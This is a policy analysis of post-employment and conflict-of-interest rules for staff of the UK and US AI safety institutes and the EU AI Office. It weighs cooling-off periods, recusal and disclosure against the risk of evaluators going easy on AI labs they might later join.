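| Grade | How long the rules apply | When the person must apply | Who decides | What the government publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and SCS3 (directors general) | Two years | For every new job | The prime minister, advised by the Civil Service Commission | Usually the Commission's advice |
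| SCS2 and SCS1 (directors and deputy directors) | Two years | If a trigger applies | The department | A summary of the decision |
| Below SCS1 | One year, or exceptionally up to two | If a trigger applies | The department | Nothing routinely |

Departing staff must apply for approval to take a new job if they meet any of seven conditions. Several concern their past work. They must apply if, in their last two years, they had official dealings with the new employer, worked on policy that affected it or made decisions that affected it. Repeated dealings with the employer at any time in their career also count, as does having seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The remaining conditions cover jobs that involve lobbying and some consultancy work. A tester who has examined unreleased models from several labs would meet at least two of the seven conditions, whichever lab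 made the offer.

Under the Business Appointment Rules, applicants need approval before they accept or announce a job, and a manager normally countersigns the form. But the rules do not require anyone to stop working on a company's affairs while looking for a job there. A department's own conflict-of-interest policy may require staff to declare earlier that they are looking. Without such a policy, a tester could go on examining a lab's models until they applied for approval to work there.

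The rules cover permanent and fixed-term civil servants, and civil servants on loan to other organisations. They don't mention people on loan to the civil service from outside organisations, although UK AISI's job adverts mention secondment as another way to join. Munby (2023), then the science department's top official, told a House of Lords committee that everyone appointed to the taskforce that became UK AISI would be subject to the standard rules at the end of their term. This probably included secondees, but it isn't clear how the rules would work for them, since they remain employed by the organisation they return to.

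### What the government can require

A department can approve a job unconditionally or attach conditions that last up to two years from the person's last day of paid service. The conditions can include a waiting period, a lobbying ban, or a requirement to stay out of particular areas of the new employer's business. The last of these could be the most useful for testers. A lab might hire someone who had tested a rival's safeguards but keep them off any project where that knowledge would help.

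Only permanent secretaries face an automatic waiting period. It lasts three months, and the Civil Service Commission can recommend waiving it. Permanent secretaries and directors general are normally banned from lobbying for two years. For everyone else, the department decides on restrictions case by case.

A civil servant who has to wait before starting a new job has no right to pay in the meantime. The department should try to find the person other work. If it can't, it may consider compensation, but it must consult the Cabinet Office first. A researcher deciding whether to join UK AISI therefore can't know whether a later waiting period would be paid.

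The Business Appointment Rules carry no criminal penalty, and a department has little power over people who no longer work for it. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reported in July that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a government watchdog, wanted stronger rules. The Civil Service Commission, which advises on the most senior cases, had asked for suggested changes a month earlier, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026). Reform need not mean longer bans, since the Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* presents it as part of opening up the civil service, which would also involve making it easier for people to join and leave.

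### Two moves to Anthropic

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran UK AISI until July 2026. DSIT's published decisions for 2025 include two about people who joined Anthropic, but neither entry lists UK AISI as the person's unit.

Daisy McGregor was deputy director for AI international policy, a policy post rather than a testing one. She left on 28 February 2025 and started in Anthropic's external affairs team in London 18 days later. DSIT immediately recused her from all live policy discussions, told her not to engage with the government for three months after leaving, and banned her from lobbying it for a year.

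The lobbying ban had wide exemptions. It stopped McGregor from seeking government business for Anthropic, or policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular. But it allowed her to build relationships with the government, share Anthropic's research and work on any area where Anthropic's and the government's interests were "aligned". The decision does not specify who judges whether their interests are aligned.

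McGregor could also work on all aspects of the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which DSIT had published two weeks before she left. Perhaps DSIT wanted the cooperation to succeed and thought she could help. But DSIT, which set her conditions, also had an interest in good relations with her new employer. UK AISI would be in the same position if one of its testers left for a lab, because it depends on the labs for access to models.

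James Lowe, head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. A conference biography, AI Engineer's *James Lowe*, lists him at the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a separate team that builds AI tools for government departments. While still in government, he had to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic. After leaving, he could not use privileged information and had to check the rules before taking any further job. The entry lists no waiting period or lobbying ban.

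Lowe's case shows that the rules may place few restrictions on a technical recruit beyond the duty of confidentiality, which is hard to enforce. If a researcher avoids an approach because they know a competitor tried it and failed, nobody outside the lab is likely to notice.

### How the restrictions compare

The department's treatment of the two Anthropic recruits looks fairly mild compared with its other decisions. The table below combines entries from 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 (DSIT, 2026).

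| Former post | New employer | Days between jobs | Lobbying ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, AI international policy (McGregor) | Anthropic | 18 | One year, with wide exemptions |
| Head of AI engineering (Lowe) | Anthropic | 1 | None listed |
| Director, AI opportunities and AI policy | Nscale, a data-centre company | Not given | One year |
| Head of AI incubation | Tony Blair Institute | 13 | One year |
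| Director of communications | England and Wales Cricket Board | 16 | One year |
| Deputy director, strategic engagement | One Small Thing, a charity | 8 | Two years |

The person who joined a charity faced a lobbying ban twice as long as McGregor's. There may be good reasons for this, but the summaries omit what each person had worked on and what the new job involved, so an outsider can't tell what principle connects the decisions.

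Some of the entries also look careless. One for an official who joined Universities UK still contains the template text "[Insert Company Name]" and gives the lobbying ban as "6 months/one year". If the official received the same wording, they would have had difficulty knowing when the ban ended.

Together with DSIT's list for 2023 and 2024, these records contain 13 decisions between July 2023 and March 2026. None imposed a waiting period. In ten of the 11 entries that give both dates, the person started the new job within three weeks. The lists cover only jobs that people took up, so they would omit anyone who withdrew because the department proposed a long wait. The rules may therefore have deterred some moves that the public can't see.

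### What the public record leaves out

None of the 13 entries names UK AISI, but staff may still have left it for a lab. DSIT publishes decisions only for SCS1, SCS2 and special advisers of equivalent level, and many entries, including Lowe's, give a job title without a unit.

Even highly paid researchers at UK AISI may be too junior for the lists. The top salary in a 2026 job advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, is £145,000, but only £74,605 of that is base pay and the rest is a technical allowance. The senior civil service pay scale started at about £76,000 in 2024, so a researcher on £145,000 is probably in a grade below it. In that case the rules would normally apply for only one year, and the department would not routinely publish its decision.

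Nitarshan Rajkumar's departure shows that an empty list of decisions reveals little. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Rajkumar, one of UK AISI's founding members, announced in August 2024 that he was leaving. DSIT reported no decisions for that quarter. He may have been below the senior grades, or his next role may not have met any of the triggers, but we can't tell which from the public record.

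In July 2026 the government redistributed DSIT's functions and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Decisions about the institute's senior leavers should therefore now appear in the Cabinet Office's lists, which also cover only SCS1 and SCS2. Anyone tracking departures from the institute will need to check both departments' lists.

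Britain could publish much more without naming junior staff. An annual count of applications from departing UK AISI staff, with the type of employer and the conditions imposed, would show how often researchers leave for labs and whether any have to wait before starting.

### American limits on former officials

The main American law is a federal criminal statute, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. It restricts what former officials may do on someone else's behalf but does not stop them from taking a job.

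Former officials of any rank may never contact the federal government on behalf of someone else, with the intent to influence it, about a particular matter that they worked on "personally and substantially". The matter must have involved specific parties when they worked on it, and the United States must be a party to it or have a direct and substantial interest in it. A separate two-year ban, which affects managers more than testers, covers such matters that were pending under an official's responsibility during the last year of service, even if the official did not work on them.

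Senior employees, defined by salary, also face the one-year contact ban that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied, which applies even to matters they did not work on. The ban would probably cover CAISI's director but not most of its researchers, because pay at NIST broadly follows the standard federal scale.

Both the permanent ban and the one-year ban allow a former tester to advise colleagues who deal with the government. The law also exempts communications made solely to provide scientific or technological information, if they follow procedures acceptable to the agency. A former CAISI researcher could therefore use such procedures to explain a lab's test results to former colleagues, but could not argue for a milder conclusion about a model the researcher had evaluated in government.

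### Whether a model evaluation counts as a matter with specific parties

The permanent ban does little to restrict CAISI staff unless a model evaluation counts as a particular matter involving specific parties. No court or published ethics ruling appears to have decided whether it does. Under federal ethics regulations, such a matter is typically a proceeding that affects the parties' legal rights or an isolatable transaction between identified parties. The regulations' examples include contracts, licences, product approvals and enforcement cases.

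An evaluation grants no licence and imposes no penalty, so it does not fit most of those examples. But when CAISI tests an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer, the test is a distinct piece of work between two identified parties, which looks enough like a transaction for the ban to apply. The agreement itself is an even clearer case, so an official who negotiated one with a lab should not later represent that lab in a dispute over the agreement's terms.

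The ban is less certain to apply when CAISI tests a publicly available model without the developer's involvement. The report may name only one company, but CAISI has no transaction with it. Work on general testing standards almost certainly falls outside the ban, because it concerns all developers. Someone could help write a standard at CAISI, join a lab, and argue about that standard on the lab's behalf, subject only to the one-year ban if it applied.

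It can also be hard to tell whether two evaluations are the same matter. A tester might examine one of a lab's models, join the lab, and a year later want to discuss its next model with CAISI. Under the regulations, the answer depends on whether the basic facts, the parties and the confidential information are the same or related, and on how much time has passed. If each evaluation is a separate matter, a permanent ban could lose most of its effect as soon as the lab replaces the model. If the whole testing agreement is one matter, the ban could last as long as the agreement does. CAISI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its interpretation.

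### Recusal while looking for a job

American law restricts serving officials more tightly than the British rules do. Section 208 of Title 18 makes it a crime for officials to take part in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of any organisation with which they are negotiating for a job or have an arrangement about one.

The ethics regulations extend the duty to an earlier stage. Officials generally begin "seeking employment" when they approach an employer about a possible job, or when they respond to an approach with anything other than a refusal. They must then stand aside from matters that would affect that employer. If an official sends an unsolicited CV and hears nothing, the duty ends after two months. A tester who sent a CV to a lab on 1 March and heard nothing would have to stop testing its models until May, but could then resume even if they still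 wanted the job.

The rules make an exception for an official whose work affects a prospective employer only as part of an industry. Someone writing a standard for all AI developers could send a CV to one of them without having to stand aside. The duty to stand aside would begin if the company showed interest and the official did not turn it down.

These recusal rules apply only if the work would have a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances. A public finding that a model was dangerous might well have such an effect, but a private report on improving its safeguards might not. The agency can still tell an employee to stand aside if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, and it would be sensible to tell an evaluator to do so in both cases.

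Section 208 also covers the interests of an organisation on whose board an official sits, so it probably required at least part of the recusal that the OpenAI Foundation announced when Christiano joined its board. His recusal from evaluations of every other company's models appears to go further than the law requires.

No additional ethics pledge appears to be in force. In January 2021 President Biden required political appointees to sign one. It extended senior appointees' one-year contact ban to two years and, for a year after they left, barred them from helping others lobby behind the scenes. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In his first term he had imposed his own pledge, with a five-year lobbying ban, but revoked it on the last full day of that term. Both pledges applied only to political appointees, so neither would have covered most of CAISI's researchers.

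### Leaving the EU's AI Office

Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations covers European Commission officials, including those in the AI Office, as well as temporary and contract staff. Anyone who wants to take up a new occupation, paid or unpaid, within two years of leaving must inform the institution.

If the job relates to what the person did in their last three years of service, and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the Commission may forbid it or attach conditions. An AI Office engineer who had investigated a lab and then went to work there would almost certainly meet the first test. The second test leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. The Commission has 30 working days to decide, and if it doesn't, the person may take the job.

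Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their former institution about matters they handled during their last three years. The Commission should in principle impose this ban in every case, and it must publish information about such cases each year. As in Britain, the public therefore learns more about senior officials who leave than about engineers who do.

The power to forbid departing staff from taking a job is stronger than any American legal restriction on such moves and resembles a long British waiting period. It suits the AI Office, whose staff can help to impose large fines. But the rule depends on case-by-case judgement, so recruits can't know in advance which jobs they will be able to take when they leave.

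### Rules on arrival

Governments also need rules for people who arrive with shares in a lab or a recent job there. The fullest public example is the agreement Ian Hogarth made when he became chair of the taskforce that preceded UK AISI. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his holdings in the first three, as well as his stake in Faculty, an AI company the department considered out of scope. He arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his investment in Stability AI.

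The agreement set the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened between his appointment and the sale, including his own actions. Without such a term, a chair who sold slowly could gain from a favourable decision while technically complying with an order to divest.

Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed not to take part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within UK AISI's scope, and not to share non-public information from his government role. He also agreed to stand aside from government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He could still hold small passive stakes in such companies through investment funds.

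In October 2023, four months after Hogarth's appointment, Munby wrote that measures for his various holdings were still being put in place. She declined to publish the signed agreement because it was commercially sensitive, though the department later disclosed its main terms. When someone asked for the full declarations of Clifford and Saul Klein, who both held government positions and shares in Faculty, DSIT (2024) disclosed only part of the information.

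In the United States, section 208 would stop a CAISI official who owned shares in a lab from taking part in matters affecting the lab's finances. Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, but a direct stake in a private company is not. Employees who have to sell can apply to defer the capital gains tax, which makes divestment cheaper for someone whose shares have risen sharply. Under the ethics regulations, new officials should also stand aside for a year from matters in which a former employer is a party if their impartiality would be in doubt, unless the agency authorises them to take part. A director who came straight from a major lab might therefore need a waiver to oversee some of CAISI's most important tests, or have to leave them to a deputy.

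Clifford's case produced a stronger safeguard than recusal. As chair of a public body, he came under a code of conduct for board members. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that during Clifford's last weeks as chair, ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic and should report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. Unlike recusal, a ban on new partnerships also prevents colleagues from favouring the chair's employer. An AI institute could hardly copy this ban, because it can't stop testing a major lab's models whenever one of its leaders has ties to that lab.

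## Which findings carry over to AI institutes, and which rules might help

No published study appears to have tested whether AI evaluators go easy on labs they hope to join, so the evidence has to come from studies of other officials. Their jobs only partly resemble an evaluator's. The table compares them with a tester's job at UK AISI or CAISI.

| | AI evaluator | Patent examiner | Credit analyst | SEC trial lawyer | Bank supervisor |
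|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room for judgement | Wide, over which attacks to try, when to stop and how to word the result | Wide, with little real supervision | Moderate, because a committee decides | Narrow, because supervisors review the work | Fairly wide, over how to rate a bank |
| Can the employer see a favour? | Often, if the lab works with the tester directly | Yes, because official letters name the examiner | Usually, because the analyst meets the borrower | Partly, because a team handles each case | Usually, because examiners deal with the bank |
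| Likely private employers | A handful of labs | Many law firms | Many banks and other issuers | Many law firms | Many banks |
| How errors come to light | Another tester or an attacker finds the flaw | Later citations give a rough guide | Later corrections and defaults | Rarely, because most cases settle | Sometimes, when a bank fails |
| Legal power over the firm | None | Grants or refuses a patent | None | Sues for penalties | Restricts the bank's business |

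The patent study is most relevant to an evaluator's discretion. A tester could help a lab by giving up on an attack too early, much as an examiner could help a law firm by accepting broader claims. Examiners were also generous to firms near their future employer. That finding may matter even more for the institutes, because a tester who would accept an offer from any leading lab has a reason to be lenient with all of them. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because patent examiners decide alone and testers work in teams.

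Credit analysts are the closest match to AI institute staff. The prospect of a bank job made analysts at Moody's more accurate overall, apparently because banks could see who was good. Labs can probably also see which institute staff are good. According to *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute, successful applicants may collaborate with teams from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the red team publishes research such as new automated attack methods.

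Kempf concluded that the gain in accuracy outweighed the favours. That conclusion is harder to apply to AI institutes, because most testers who join a lab will have tested its models.

The SEC study is of limited help for AI institutes. It suggests that employers value expertise even when it has been used against their side, but it included no lawyers who joined a firm they had litigated against. It also measured charges and penalties, which neither institute can bring or impose.

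Bank supervisors, like evaluators, have continuing relationships with firms and keep many of their findings confidential. The studies of job flows counted enforcement orders, so they have little bearing on institutes that can't issue any, though they are more relevant to the EU's AI Office. The European study of supervisors who came from banks is more relevant to the institutes, because several of UK AISI's leaders came from labs. It found that a bank's share price rose briefly when one of its former employees joined the supervisor's board.

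An evaluator's errors are easier to detect for some risks than for others. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving contrasts safeguards against misuse with loss of control of an AI system. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have deployed defences, so a second tester can try to break the same defences and show that the first one missed something. Experts disagree about how plausible loss of control is and what it would look like. A mild verdict on that risk could be lenient, mistaken or correct, and it might be years before anyone knows which. Economic models of capture imply that evaluators are more likely to do favours for developers when they assess loss of control than when they test misuse safeguards.

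### A few employers that pay partly in shares

Law firms usually hire former patent examiners, rather than the inventors whose patents the examiners approved. An AI lab that benefits from a mild report can itself hire the person who wrote it. The lab also deals with the institute repeatedly, which in De Chiara and Schwarz's model makes an unwritten promise of a job easier to keep. And because there are so few labs, a tester who annoys one loses a larger share of the possible jobs than a patent examiner who annoys one law firm.

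The pay gap is large. The top salary in the institute's advert is £145,000, while Anthropic advertised a safety research job in London at £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares. A later copy of Anthropic's advert, Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* from June 2026, gave £260,000 to £370,000. As in the worked example of the inspector, a gap like this strengthens the incentive but does not determine whether it favours leniency or strictness.

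The effect of shares on a tester's incentives depends on when the tester receives them. A tester who already owns shares in a lab gains if a favourable report raises the lab's value. A tester who expects to join next year may gain from a lower share price, because a grant worth a fixed sum would then include more shares. The promise of shares makes the job more attractive, but it gives the tester no separate reason to report favourably on the lab before joining. Shares kept from an earlier job are a bigger problem, and probably a common one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of labs, notes that many experts on frontier AI own equity in the companies.

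### Staff who joined because they were worried

Many people at UK AISI seem to have joined because they are afraid of what AI could do, and few patent examiners have a comparable motive. Irving wrote that market forces constantly push labs to choose speed over caution. He also found it a relief to leave work that might speed up AI as well as make it safer. He later described the institute as the first place he had worked where everyone took AI so seriously.

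In Brezis and Weiss's model, such people put a high weight on public welfare, so a lab would have to offer them a lot to make a dishonest report worthwhile. They have also already turned down lab salaries. These are good reasons to expect less favouritism than among patent examiners or credit analysts, although Irving was writing partly to attract recruits and can't speak for everyone.

Concern about risk doesn't remove the incentive, however, because it can also make a lab job attractive. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster may think a lab's safety team is the best place to do it, and may not want to offend the people who run that team. Strong views can also bias a tester who isn't considering a lab job. The tester might give the benefit of the doubt to a lab that seems responsible and be too hard on one that doesn't. Rules on later employment wouldn't reduce that bias.

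### Leniency that comes from the institution

An institute whose staff had no interest in lab jobs could still be lenient with labs, because it needs access to their models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the worry that close relations between officials and leading companies could distort oversight, especially where oversight rests on voluntary commitments the industry devised. These relations have since become closer. The AI Security Institute announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind under the heading "Deepening our partnership".

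AI institutes can lose access to new models quickly. Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test the models the two labs released on 22 September 2026. According to the Politico story on which the article was based, the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

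Nothing in the article suggests that either lab was punishing the institute for a harsh finding. But a manager who has just lost access to several models may well become more careful about upsetting the companies that supply them, and testers would then feel pressure from the manager.

Testers may be lenient with labs because they hope to work for one or because their institute depends on labs for access to models, and these two causes should produce different patterns. If career incentives are the cause, testers who want to leave for a lab should be more lenient than their colleagues. If dependence on access is the cause, all testers should be more lenient with labs that could withdraw access, whatever their own plans, and most lenient when access is in doubt. A cooling-off rule could help only with career incentives. To address dependence on access, an institute would need a legal right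 to test models, or funding and prestige that don't depend on early access.

The New York Times reported that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is some evidence against general leniency toward AI companies. Outsiders can't tell from this how many gaps the testers missed, or how firmly they described the ones they found.

### Why a lab might want the strictest tester

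Labs need people who can find weaknesses in models. The tasks in Anthropic's London job advert include building tools to evaluate new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and training models to subvert the company's own safety techniques. UK AISI's red team does similar work. A tester who had overlooked obvious weaknesses would be a poor candidate, and the lab would have a good chance of learning about the oversight, since attackers might find those weaknesses later.

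A lab also benefits directly from rigorous testing. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us." Banks and law firms' clients rarely have as much reason to welcome an official's criticism. Von Knebel's policy brief on AI regulation, *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, cites studies in which industry often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average.

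The same brief cites evidence that commissioners who later joined an industry became more supportive of its interests in their final year of office. The two findings are easier to reconcile if we separate testing from reporting. A lab benefits when a tester finds a flaw and tells the lab privately, but it may lose when the institute tells ministers or the public that the model is dangerous. A tester who hopes to work at a lab therefore has good reason to test thoroughly and write a tactful summary.

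If that is right, the wording of conclusions needs more protection than the red-teaming does. The people to watch would include the managers and policy staff who decide what to publish, as well as the researchers. A study of how many flaws testers find could also miss the favours and make the institutes look clean.

### How hard a direct test would be

Suppose that testers normally report a serious weakness in 70 per cent of their tests, and that those hoping to join the lab concerned report one in only 60 per cent. A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, can use a rule of thumb:

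n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d² = 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 340

where n is the number of yes-or-no findings needed in each group, p is the normal rate and d is the difference. A more exact formula gives about 355 for a fall to 60 per cent and 290 for a rise to 80 per cent.

Comparing only leavers with stayers could mislead, because the two groups may differ in ability or taste. To copy the patent study, a researcher would need four groups: leavers testing their future employer, leavers testing other labs, stayers testing that same employer, and stayers testing the other labs. Comparing the gap between leavers and stayers at the future employer with the gap at other labs doubles the statistical noise, so each group would need about 670 findings, or nearly 2,700 in all.

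Findings from one evaluation also tend to resemble each other, because they share a model and a team. If each evaluation produced 20 findings with a correlation of 0.2 between them, even the simple comparison would need about 1,600 findings per group, from roughly 80 evaluations.

The public record is much smaller than that. Neither institute appears to publish a full count of its evaluations. Budd's letter cites two CAISI reports, both on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and NIST's later items bring the total to at least five, all on Chinese models. UK AISI publishes more about Western models. A report can contain dozens of test results, but many are scores from automated tasks, which reveal little about one person's judgement.

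*Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives for private regulators of AI, argued that researchers should design formal tests for collusion in AI oversight. The institutes are in the best position to run such a test because they hold the internal records. A study that measured the hours a tester spent on a model, or the number of attacks they tried before stopping, would need fewer observations than one that used yes-or-no outcomes, because each observation would carry more information.

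In principle, an institute could also run an experiment by planting a known weakness in a model and seeing which testers found it. But the testers would have to believe that the model came from a lab they might want to join, so the institute would have to deceive its own staff. Even then, the institute could need a long time to collect enough results, because it has only around 100 technical staff and few of them leave for labs in any year.

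### What a six-month wait would cost

Somebody has to bear the cost of a waiting period, and the UK AISI advert can be used to estimate it. On top of salary, the institute pays a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base pay, which excludes the technical allowance. The table assumes the leaver has an offer of £260,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range in June 2026. The two lower institute salaries are the midpoints of pay bands in the advert, and all figures are before tax.

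| | On £70,000 at the institute | On £110,000 | On £145,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' institute salary | £35,000 | £55,000 | £72,500 |
| Six months' pension contribution | £5,800 | £8,900 | £10,800 |
| Cost to the institute if it pays | £40,800 | £63,900 | £83,300 |
| Leaver's lost salary if the wait is unpaid | £130,000 | £130,000 | £130,000 |
| Leaver's lost salary if the institute pays | £95,000 | £75,000 | £57,500 |

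An unpaid wait would cost the most senior researcher almost eleven months of institute pay. With an offer at the top of Anthropic's range, the loss would be £185,000. The figure for the most junior researcher is probably too high, because a lab might offer that person less.

Shares could add a lot to the loss. A lab might promise a recruit shares worth £300,000 and fix the number of shares on the day the recruit starts. If the share price rises by half during the wait, the recruit misses a gain of £150,000. The institute could not reasonably compensate people for that.

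Paying leavers' salaries while they wait, on the other hand, looks affordable for the British institute. If ten people on the top salary left for labs in one year, six months' pay and pension for all of them would come to about £833,000, or 1.3 per cent of the annual budget. The cost would be a little higher with payroll taxes, which the table omits. It could be lower if leavers spent the time on useful work that didn't involve lab secrets, such as training new staff. CAISI would find it harder, because paying ten leavers, say, $100,000 each would take a tenth of its $10 million budget.

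The benefits of the wait are less clear. It would mainly protect inside information. UK AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, which suggests that the field moves quickly, and labs fix many of the flaws that testers report. After six months, much of what a tester knows about an unreleased model would be out of date, though knowledge of a lab's general research approach would last longer.

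A waiting period would probably do less to prevent favours. Brezis and Weiss's argument depends on a real risk that the job will disappear during the wait, and a good AI researcher can be fairly confident that some lab will still be hiring in six months. A narrower rule, modelled on the bank examiners' ban, would cover only labs whose models the person had tested. But someone who had tested every leading model would have to wait before joining any of those labs, so the narrower rule would be almost as broad as a general one.

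### Matching the other rules to the harms

A contact ban only needs to last as long as the contacts are useful. *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door*, a paper by Holman and Esser for the campaign group Public Citizen, cites a study of former Senate staff who became lobbyists. The revenue they generated fell by an average of 24 per cent when the senator they had worked for left office. Contacts at CAISI may lose their value even faster, because its leadership has changed so often. A ban of a year or two might cover most of the period in which a former director's contacts are useful.

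A different restriction might be more useful for researchers. Holman and Esser criticise the "strategic consulting" loophole, which lets former officials run a lobbying campaign from behind the scenes, and count 13 states that have taken steps to close it. An institute could similarly bar former testers, for a limited time, from helping a lab prepare for the institute's own tests. This would address a more realistic problem than lobbying by former testers, because someone who knows the tests could help a model pass them without making it safer. But the same person might also help the lab make real improvements, and it would often be hard to tell which they were doing.

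The British rules would be stronger if they required recusal as soon as a tester starts talking to a lab about a job. Merely receiving an approach should not require recusal. Labs and recruiters presumably message good researchers all the time, and if each message disqualified its recipient, a lab could remove the institute's best testers from its case by writing to them. The American rule avoids this because an official who promptly refuses an approach does not have to stand aside.

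A tester who has to tell a line manager about every conversation with a lab may prefer to say nothing. An institute could let staff report to a separate ethics officer, who would arrange a change of duties without announcing the reason. The officer would need to understand the industry. One of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) said that government ethics offices often lacked knowledge of the industry and of the different roles within AI companies. The officer might also have to decide whether a tester who is talking to one lab can keep testing its rivals. Barring the tester from all of them is safer, but it leaves a small team short-staffed.

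*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they audit, though it acknowledges that the details need more work. A divestment rule makes sense for the institutes too, particularly for anyone who signs off a report. It protects against a clear conflict of interest, and the cost falls mostly on well-paid people, though some of them may give up a lot of money.

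Of these measures, only a second reviewer could catch leniency whatever the tester's motive. A colleague could repeat a random sample of tests without seeing the first results, then write a separate summary. If the institute repeated one test in five, testing would take about 20 per cent more staff time. As in the worked example of the inspector, a higher risk of detection could be enough to make strictness pay better than leniency. Two honest red teams can still find different flaws, so a single disagreement would not prove leniency. A pattern of disagreement over many tests would be more informative, and the repeated tests would supply some of the data that a direct study needs.

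*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests rotating staff between roles. The institutes could change who tests which lab, so that nobody spends years with the same company. Rotation would do little to reduce the influence of a hoped-for job if the tester would be happy to work at any of the labs. An internal reviewer can't correct a bias that comes from management either, because the reviewer and the tester have the same boss. The two institutes could review samples of each other's work. They have already produced a joint assessment of Kimi K3, but the September dispute over access makes such reviews harder for American models.

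Publishing testing methods would make it harder for staff to favour a lab and help outsiders notice if an institute is too lenient. An institute can't publish working attacks on a live model, but it could state how many hours the team spent, how many attempts it made and what rule it used to decide when to stop. A lab that received two hours of testing while its rivals received six would then stand out. It would be better to publish these details after each round, so that labs can't train their models for the test in advance.

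The easiest measure is to publish an annual count of exits. This would show whether the institutes have a problem large enough to justify stronger rules, though it would not prevent favours. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) and von Knebel both propose disclosing officials' meetings with the companies they oversee. That would help most with labs' influence on senior staff, which doesn't depend on anyone changing jobs.

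### Recruitment and the case for strict rules

Proposals for AI bodies differ over how far governments should restrict the jobs officials take after they leave. *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* both recommend cooling-off periods before officials join AI companies. von Knebel suggests that regulators wait at least two years before working for a firm they used to oversee, but concedes that cooling-off periods may deter talented candidates.

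At the salaries in the example, a two-year unpaid wait would cost someone with a £260,000 offer £520,000. Paying a top researcher to wait that long would cost the institute about £333,000. Either rule would be hard to defend at an institute that already pays far below the market. Law and Long found that utility commissioners were less expert in states with revolving-door laws, which hints that the institute would also end up with less expert staff.

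*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside evaluators inside labs, makes the recruitment argument more directly, warning that cooling-off periods restrict people's careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. It also argues that excluding everyone with previous ties to a lab would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. It therefore puts more weight on disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion to the risk.

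The best argument on the other side is that weak scrutiny can do harm even when excellent people carry it out. The institutes have no legal powers, so they rely heavily on people believing them. One well-publicised case of a tester joining a lab just after clearing its model could damage that trust, even if the test was sound. When Matt Clifford gave up his public post, the peer Beeban Kidron said rebuilding trust needed a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens, according to The Next Web.

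The problem may also grow. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected the revolving door in AI policy to approach the scale of the defence industry's, because so much money could depend on how an agency interprets one line of law. Another thought that most credible leaders in the field either had ties to industry or would seek a job there after government. Rules on such moves are easier to introduce before many people have planned their careers around making them.

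Strict rules might deter fewer people at the institutes than at an ordinary agency, because many of the staff came for reasons other than money. Fisman and colleagues found that restrictions on state legislators mostly discouraged moderates, not strongly ideological candidates, from running. An institute with a long waiting period might attract people who would never work at a lab. They would have little reason to do labs favours, but they would know less about how labs work, and some might be too quick to find danger. The SEC apparently managed to recruit under a one-year contact ban, but a contact ban doesn't interrupt anyone's salary the way a waiting period can.

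*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, people who have recently left a lab could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. An institute could use the same approach for staff arriving from labs and staff leaving for them. Recent arrivals could build tools or test other companies' models while colleagues assessed their old employer, and people about to leave could hand over their cases but keep working.

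It would also help to tell candidates exactly what the restrictions are before they apply. The UK AISI advert gives the exact pension contribution but doesn't mention restrictions on later jobs. A fixed wait of a few months at full pay, stated in the advert, would probably deter fewer candidates than an unspecified restriction that could last up to two years and might be unpaid.
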